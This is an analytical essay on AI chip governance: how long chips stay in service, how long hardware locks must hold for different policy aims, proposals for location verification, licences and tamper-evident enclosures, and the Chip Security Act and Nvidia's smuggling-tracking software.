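A chip stops being competitive when it can no longer do useful work at a price anyone would pay. Prices for older chips are the most direct evidence of when that happens. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing power was still scarce (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). He also expected Meta to keep using its GPUs for a while after it had fully depreciated them. Nvidia introduced the H100's generation, Hopper, in 2022, so the design was about four years old by then.

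Zuckerberg's podcast remark is some evidence against the idea that a chip automatically becomes worthless in its third or fourth year. But his company owns a great many of these chips, and a remark is much weaker evidence than a series of rental or resale prices. Rajgopal warns that even those prices can mislead, because the market for used AI chips is thin and prices swing with shortages and gluts.

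Feeley's good counterargument is that an operator limited by electricity may remove a working chip to make room for one that does more per watt. New designs arrive often enough for this to matter. An anonymous wiki page, *GPU Depreciation*, lists Nvidia's Hopper in 2022, an updated Hopper in 2023–24, Blackwell in 2024–25, an updated Blackwell in 2025–26 and Rubin in 2026–27. The Indian Express' *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* reports that companies typically release AI chips a year or more apart, but Meta plans to launch one of its own about every six months through 2027.

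A new generation does not always bring a large improvement. The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips* reports a 25-fold increase in computing power between the first and last of four Meta designs. That figure compares different number formats, because the last chip supports a faster, less precise format that the first doesn't. With 8-bit numbers, which all four support, the increase is about eightfold. The last chip also draws more than twice as much power, so its 8-bit performance per watt is about four times as high.

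Most of that improvement came in one step, from a chip for ranking and recommendations to a general-purpose one. From the second design to the fourth, 8-bit performance per watt rose by only 18%, although memory bandwidth, which matters greatly for running language models, tripled. If each generation takes six months, performance per watt doubles in about nine months at the average pace of the whole series, but in more than four years at the pace of the last three designs. An old chip's relative value could plausibly take any time between those two figures to halve, so the two-year half-life used below is only a reasonable middle value.

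Old chips also matter less as the total stock grows. Meta plans to double its computing capacity from 7 gigawatts in 2026 to 14 in 2027, according to The Indian Express. If it retires nothing, equipment installed by the end of 2026 will use half of Meta's computing power capacity a year later. If the new chips do twice as much computing per watt, the older equipment will supply a third of the total computing.

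Suppose the world's installed computing power doubled every year, and everyone bought the same chip design for two years before switching to the next. When its sales ended, that design would make up 75% of all installed computing power. Two years later it would make up 19%, and two years after that, 5%, even if nobody retired any chips. This is the best support for the planned-obsolescence argument, and it holds even if chips last a long time. But it only helps when a chip's share of the total is what matters for a policy, because ten thousand old chips can still do as much work as when they were new.

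Chips that leave a large company's data centre may keep working elsewhere. 李 reports that the actual replacement cycle at the biggest cloud companies is moving towards three to five years, shorter than the lifespans in most of their accounts. Feeley expects their older chips to end up with smaller businesses that would never buy new ones. A restriction on location or use may matter most when the chips change hands, because a regulator is likely to know less about the new owner.

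### Eight years from launch to last use

Attackers can start work on a chip's lock as soon as the chip goes on sale, but its maker may go on selling the same design for years. The longest period for which the lock could matter is:

governance window = time on sale + service life of the last chip sold

If a company sells a design for two years and each chip stays in use for six, the window is eight years. With the three-year lifetime that O'Gara and colleagues assume, the window would still be five years, not three. Counting only the two years between generations would leave out the chips already in data centres.

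How much of that window a lock has to cover depends on how the value of restricting a chip changes with age. Take one chip, bought at launch and used for six years, whose lock breaks after three. If the value is constant, the lock has protected half of it. If the value halves every two years, the share is:

share protected = (1 − 2^(−3/2)) / (1 − 2^(−6/2)) = 0.646 / 0.875 ≈ 74%

The fraction is the value from the first three years divided by the value from all six. "Value" here means what the policy gains from the restriction, which may fall faster or more slowly than the chip's price.

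The result is worse for a whole production run, because the lock protects the last chips sold for the shortest time. The next table assumes that sales are steady for two years and that every chip is used for six years. The "halving" columns measure the decline in value from the design's launch, since a chip bought in the second year of sales is already somewhat out of date.

| Lock breaks after launch | One chip bought at launch, value halving every 2 years | Same chip, constant value | All chips sold, value halving every 2 years | All chips sold, constant value |
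|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 17% | 11% | 4% |
| 3 years | 74% | 50% | 58% | 33% |
| 5 years | 94% | 83% | 86% | 67% |

A break after three years could therefore leave between a quarter and two thirds of the value unprotected. A break after one year is especially damaging because half the chips have not been sold yet. The maker might fix the flaw in those chips, which would improve the figures in the last two columns.

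### What can lengthen the window

Better algorithms let an old chip do things it couldn't do when it was new. Suppose the computation needed to train a model with a particular dangerous ability halves every year. If the training takes 16,000 chips in the year they go on sale, it takes 500 of the same chips five years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists gains in algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to any policy that relies on controlling computing power. These gains also help the owners of new chips, so they don't make old chips more competitive. They matter more when a policy aims to keep a specific ability out of reach than when it aims to keep one country ahead of another.

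Running a finished model takes less hardware than training it. A large training run ties thousands of chips together for weeks, but a company can run the resulting model on separate small groups of chips, with each group serving different users. TheCUBE Research expects today's training equipment to move on to other uses, which it thinks will keep service lives at about five years despite faster innovation. A restriction that covers only large training runs may stop mattering once a chip moves to other work. If the policy also covers running models, the hardware lock has to last for the chip's whole service life.

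Export controls can keep old chips in use. Feeley's operator removes an old chip because a more efficient one is available, but a buyer who can't legally obtain the new chip may have to choose between the old chip and no chip. For that buyer, the constant-value columns of the table are probably closer to the truth. A government that withholds new chips more strictly may therefore need its restrictions on old ones to last longer.

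A glut of computing power could shorten the commercial window. If computing power were no longer scarce, owners would have less reason to keep inefficient chips running, and Zuckerberg's remark about rising values might soon be out of date. But a restricted buyer could also acquire cheap surplus chips more easily, so a glut would not necessarily make the lock less important.

### Windows for three policy aims

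The estimates below are rough inferences from these assumptions. They are still based on two years of steady sales, and the window is the time it takes for 90% of the protectable value to arrive, because the last few per cent can take years.

A government that uses export controls to stay ahead of a rival cares about how the rival's total computing power compares with its own. Old chips matter less as the stock of newer ones grows. The 90% point comes about five and a half years after launch if their value halves every two years, and about four years after launch if it halves every year. If the rival can't replace its chips and values them equally for six years, the 90% point comes at about six and a half years. A reasonable planning range is therefore four to six and a half years, longer than the three-year lifetime would suggest but shorter than the full eight.

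**Verifying large training runs.** How long a chip stays worth restricting depends on what the rule counts as large. Ansari reports that the computation used to train the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. A cluster that could carry out one of the largest runs when it was new could therefore supply only a sixty-fourth of the computation needed for one three years later. If a rule covers only the largest runs of the day, the 90% point comes about two and a half years after launch, and the planned-obsolescence argument works well.

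Many rules use a fixed threshold instead. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets one at 10^25 operations, according to Ansari. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40% of the time completes about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year. About 16,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in 18 days, just as quickly in their sixth year as in their first. Verification under a fixed threshold therefore needs a lock that holds for at least six and a half years, or the full eight if inspectors want to cover every chip. Raising the threshold over time would shorten the window but would also exempt runs once considered large enough to check.

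A treaty that limits AI development could easily need hardware restrictions to last more than eight years. If the treaty slows the production of better chips, existing chips will take longer to become obsolete, and owners will have a reason to keep them until they fail. At a constant failure rate of 3% a year, 74% would still work after ten years, and at 8% a year, 45% would. These figures could be too high, because failure rates may rise with age. But if chips are sold over two years and used for another ten, the restrictions have to last twelve years, and even a small number of unlocked chips might matter if one side suspected the other of hiding them.

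| Policy aim | How old chips lose value | Likely window after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lead through export controls | Halving every one to two years, or not at all for a buyer who can't replace them | 4 to 6.5 years |
| Verifying the largest training runs of the day | Halving about every six months | About 2.5 years |
| Verifying all runs above a fixed size | Little or no loss while in service | 6.5 to 8 years |
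| Enforcing a long treaty | Little or no loss, and longer service lives | 8 to 12 years or more |

All these windows start when a chip with a restriction goes on sale, which may not be soon. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop the more ambitious mechanisms and another 4 years for them to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years altogether. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Meanwhile, O'Gara and colleagues point out, manufacturers are producing more and more chips without any mechanism. A long service life makes this problem worse, because an unrestricted chip sold the day before the new design arrives could stay in use for six years. If chips lasted only three years, those with broken restrictions and those that never had any would go out of use much sooner.

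## Whether outlasting the window would be enough for AI chips

Game publishers and film studios can accept a late break because most of their money has already come in by then. A government that restricts AI chips can't always accept one, because someone who unlocks enough chips near the end of the governance window may still have time to train the model the restriction exists to prevent.

### Four proposals and their attackers

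Location verification is the closest to being ready. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, at a total cost of under $1 million over several years. The method is meant to catch people who divert chips to prohibited countries. It works only if each chip's key stays secret, because anyone who had the key could answer from somewhere else.

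Expiring licences go further, because the chip needs regular permission to keep working. In a design from the research organisation RAND, a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. The attacker here is an owner without permission, such as the buyer of a smuggled chip. The basic idea has a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to activate.

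An off-switch can enforce a licence through firmware or the chip's own circuits. The researcher Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which checks the licence and controls an essential piece of logic. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up 0.5% of an H100. Petrie considers attackers who disturb the chip's power, extract its secrets or alter its circuits. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have enough room for defences against all these attacks.

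The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor in a sealed enclosure monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It could count computations, record what data a developer used, or require several governments to approve a large training run. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. FlexHEG could be used to enforce treaties, so the attacker may be a state.

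| Proposal | Main attacker | Development time | What can change after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Smugglers and resellers | Near term for software, longer for tamper-resistant hardware | Software and servers, but not a key built into the chip |
| Expiring licences | Owners without permission | Can build on existing features, but resisting physical attack needs more research | The firmware that checks the licence, if start-up security still works |
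| Embedded off-switches | Owners with laboratory equipment | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 years to become widespread | Nothing in chips already sold, because their keys are fixed |
| FlexHEG | Anyone up to a state | Several years for high physical security | Licences, but the enclosure only in new hardware |

When the authority renews a chip's monthly licence, it renews the permission but not the lock that enforces it. If attackers find a way to stop the chip from checking its licence, refusing to issue the next one has no effect. Hobbyists defeated the Nintendo Entertainment System's lock in the same way.

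### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

The main attempt to require any of this by law is the US Chip Security Act. The original bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The act was still before Congress on 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

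By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were circulating revised wording and that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group guessed that there was up to a 65% chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing. A year earlier, another chip measure was dropped from the final defence bill, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

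Even if the Act passes, it may not lead to a lock in any chip. Companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Act would make it possible to locate chips but would give nobody the power to switch them off. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online.

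Nvidia has meanwhile expanded its own tracking. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer, AI-focused cloud companies) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties.

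Fleet Intelligence is a small program on the customer's servers that sends data to a service Nvidia manages. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location from server data and communication delays. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* points out that it is neither a locator built into the chip nor a remote off-switch. How long the program would take to break matters little, because a smuggler can choose not to run it. It helps only if somebody notices the missing reports and looks for the chips.

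### What a delay can achieve

The window criterion works best for a government that wants to preserve a lead. Suppose a rival has 100 units of computing power and smuggles in chips that would add another 30. A lock makes the smuggled chips useless for three years, while the rival's other computing power doubles each year. When the rival unlocks the chips, it already has 800 units from other sources, so the chips add less than 4% instead of 30%.

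However, a rival under effective export controls can't expand that quickly. If its other capacity grows by 20% a year, it has 173 units after three years, and the smuggled chips add 17% to that. The lock on smuggled chips therefore has to last longer when export controls work better.

A chipmaker can also give each generation a better lock, as Nintendo did about sixteen months after researchers disclosed the Switch's flaw. But chips take years to design. If a fix takes two years and a new generation arrives every year, at least one more generation goes on sale with the old flaw. Firmware updates can be faster if the flaw is not in the permanent circuits.

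There may also be few generations in which to improve the mechanisms. Ansari argues that governments can impose them only while a few companies make all the most advanced chips, and suggests that this period could end between about 2032 and 2036. If work on the harder mechanisms began now, they would become widespread between about 2032 and 2035. If the period ended in about 2032, buyers could turn to unrestricted chips before the first version was fully in place.

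A third defence is to use several different lock designs, so that one break does not expose every chip. Critics of Blu-ray's encryption proposed something similar, with different keys for different discs. Whether this helps depends on how many chips the attacker needs. The table compares a single design with four equally common designs that fail independently, assuming each design has a 30% chance of failing within five years.

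| Share of all chips the attacker needs | Chance of success against one design | Chance against four designs |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter or less | 30% | 76% |
| Half | 30% | 35% |
| Three quarters | 30% | 8% |
| All | 30% | 1% |

The average share of chips exposed is 30% in both cases. Using four designs prevents a sudden loss of control over all chips, but it gives an attacker who needs only a few of them four chances instead of one. A training run on 16,000 chips, for example, would need a tiny share of the world's supply. One very good design could be safer against such an attacker than four ordinary ones.

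### Gradual losses and a single training run

When someone breaks a game's lock, the publisher loses only some of its remaining sales. But a prohibited training run may do all of its harm once someone completes it, no matter how long the chip's lock held before that.

The table shows the difference for an eight-year window. The gradual column assumes that the restriction is equally valuable throughout the window. The other two columns assume that an attacker completes one harmful run almost immediately after the break.

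| Lock breaks after | Gradual loss | One run, harm stays constant | One run, harm halves every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 years | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 7.5 years | 6% | 100% | 7% |

A lock that lasts seven and a half years protects 94% of the value by the gradual measure. But in the remaining six months, 16,000 chips could complete ten 18-day training runs, each large enough to reach the EU's threshold.

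The last column is much less alarming. If the harm from a run declines exponentially at the same rate as a product's protectable value, a break at time T leaves exp(−T/L) of the original loss in both cases. Harm that stays just as large while the lock holds therefore undermines the window criterion even more than harm that comes all at once.

A later break could do less harm because other developers may have released similar models by then, or defenders may have repaired the weaknesses that a dangerous model would exploit. A three-year delay to a model that finds software flaws would be very useful if people fixed those flaws in the meantime. But a treaty that held back AI development would also hold back the rival models that would make a late violation matter less. Better algorithms could even make the last year of the window more dangerous than the first.

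A good practical reply to the single-run objection is that one run needs thousands of unlocked chips. Ansari thinks even a state could not economically alter or probe that many individually. If one technician needs a day to unlock one chip, fifty technicians need 320 working days to unlock 16,000. But a software method that works on every chip could take almost no time. A public break may therefore be disastrous unless it requires skilled work on each chip, in which case it may be harmless.

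Console makers couldn't rely for long on modchips being hard to install, because later Xbox modchips were much easier to install than the first ones. AI chips also don't have to be in the same building to train a model together. Ansari cites reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models.

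### Models that outlast the unlocked chips

An unlocked graphics card stopped earning Ether on the day of the Merge, but a model trained on unlocked AI chips remains usable after those chips are gone. Its owner can copy it to other machines, including ones whose locks still work. If the owner publishes it, nobody can recall it or force people to install a safer version. If the chipmaker fixes the lock the following week, the fix prevents the next training run but doesn't affect the model already trained.

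Adapting a finished model also takes much less computation than training one. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to Ansari. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, 1% is 10^23, which a hundred of the chips from the earlier threshold example could perform in 29 days. A restriction that stopped only large runs would not prevent this.

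Models become outdated, and a company that wants to compete with the best ones will soon need to train another. If a policy is meant to protect a commercial or military lead, one illicit model may therefore matter for only a year or two. A model's age is less reassuring if the worry is a specific ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, because the model keeps that ability when a better one appears.

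Restrictions on running models could limit the damage. Serving millions of users takes a lot of hardware, so an illicit developer might struggle to do it without attracting attention. But a small group that wanted the model for one harmful purpose would need far less hardware. Ansari describes controls on running models as a gap in the research, since most proposals deal with training.

### Breaks that nobody announces

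For a seller, the date that matters is when a break becomes public. SlySoft's secret stock of Blu-ray keys cost the studios little until SlySoft used it. But a state could do the harm that restrictions on AI chips are meant to prevent with a method it never shared.

For this threat, the date of a public break shows at most that the lock had failed by then. A government could unlock its own chips in the second year even if nobody broke them publicly for eight. The Xbox One's long record would be weaker evidence if its likely attackers had been intelligence agencies, which have no reason to publish.

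Secrecy also weakens the argument that later generations will have better locks. Nintendo fixed the Switch because researchers made the flaw public. A maker that doesn't know about a break may copy the same weakness into its next chip. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging to be the most serious threat from states, because it could affect a whole production run without any work on individual chips.

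A state that secretly finds a method to break the restriction can't let many people use the method without risking a leak, so smugglers and ordinary companies still can't get around the restriction. The restriction therefore keeps most of its value if the main worry is that dozens of groups will train dangerous models, but one state's secret break may defeat the whole purpose of a treaty between two states.

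Large training runs are also hard to hide completely, because they draw a lot of power for weeks. But inspectors can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation using power data alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Inspectors can use it to decide where to look, but not as a substitute for a working lock or an inspection.

### Who pays when the lock fails

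Game publishers and console makers lose sales when their protection is weak. Nvidia usually doesn't lose a sale when a chip is smuggled, because somebody has already paid for it. If that chip later helps train a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on people other than Nvidia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026). He blamed a long supply chain and said that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted any of the computers. Infobae reported that less than two months earlier, the company had described known diversion as insignificant compared with the capacity China already had. Both statements could be true, and a company could sincerely consider the losses small while a government considered them unacceptable.

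Nvidia's attitude to stronger mechanisms is consistent with this difference in incentives. In August 2025 the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

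Nvidia's objection to off-switches is partly self-interested, but it also has merit. A mechanism that lets a government disable chips could let a hacker disable them too, and a successful attack on a cloud company's chips would harm innocent customers. An off-switch that is easy to hack may therefore be worse than none, which is rarely true of weak copy protection on a game.

Laws can shift some of the cost to the vendor through fines or lost export licences. The Chip Security Act also offers an incentive, as its 2025 text (ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025*) suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow larger shipments to more countries. Nvidia would therefore gain from a mechanism that regulators accept. But regulators may accept one that catches careless resellers and would not stop a state, so somebody other than the vendor has to specify which attackers the mechanism must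 stop and test whether it does.

Political pressure can have the same effect for a while. Nvidia announced its new tracking requirement three days before the Senate hearing, after weeks of criticism over suspected smuggling by Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws, and Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by the company. A requirement that a company adopts under pressure may not last as long as the chips do.

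### Evidence of tampering instead of permanent resistance

Ansari proposes a standard that depends on the attacker and does not require a lock to withstand everyone. Against companies and well-funded criminal groups, a lock should make cheating cost more than complying. Against states, it should ensure that tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency keeps accounts of the material, inspects sites and uses cameras, but it can't remotely shut down a country's reactors.

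The lock may then fail, as long as the seal around it still shows that somebody opened it. A FlexHEG enclosure could serve as this seal, because a chip that has erased its secrets after tampering can no longer prove that it is intact. A registry has to account for every chip from the factory to its destruction, or a state could unlock some chips, use them and scrap them before an inspection. Inspectors need access for as long as the agreement is in force, and their governments have to be willing to act on what they find.

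Checking a small sample may be enough to catch a large violation. If a share f of a country's chips shows signs of tampering and inspectors examine n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and unlocked 16,000 of them. Inspecting 20 gives a 97% chance of finding at least one unlocked chip. If the country has unlocked only 1,600, the chance falls to 28%, and inspectors need to examine about 220 to get back to 97%. The standard therefore works best against the large clusters that matter most for training. These figures hold only if every examination of an unlocked chip detects the tampering and the unlocked chips are among those the country has declared. Inspectors would have to find hidden chips through gaps in the registry.

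Evidence of tampering can also arrive too late. With inspections every six months, a state could finish an 18-day training run and have the model before anyone examined its chips. Tamper evidence deters such a run only if the state expects the punishment to outweigh the model's value. If the chance of detection is 97%, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough, but at 28% the penalty has to be about 3.6 times the gain. A government that believed the model would give it a decisive advantage might accept either penalty.

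The Megaspeed case shows how slow the response to a warning can be. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed and suspected that the company did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department did not add the company to its trade blacklist until more than a year later, on 23 November 2026. Warnings can also be ambiguous. Huang said that computers often sit in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre sets them up, so a chip that isn't reporting its location may not be plugged in.

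Many of the proposals rely on attestation, in which a chip or server sends a signed report of what it is running. A forged report would be worse than a missing one, because inspectors would believe that an unlocked chip was intact. The nearest test so far is TEE.fail, a physical attack on the protected environments in Intel and AMD servers, which academic researchers published in October 2025. They showed that it could also make an unprotected job on an Nvidia GPU appear protected. The attack was published about three years after Nvidia introduced the H100's generation. That is longer than the two-and-a-half-year window for verifying the largest training runs but shorter than the windows for the other policies.

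TEE.fail did not unlock a restricted AI chip, and the makers of these environments generally don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Nvidia and the server makers designed them mainly to protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud company. Treaty inspectors would have to treat the owner of the building as the attacker, so they would need to open some of the machines as well as read their reports.
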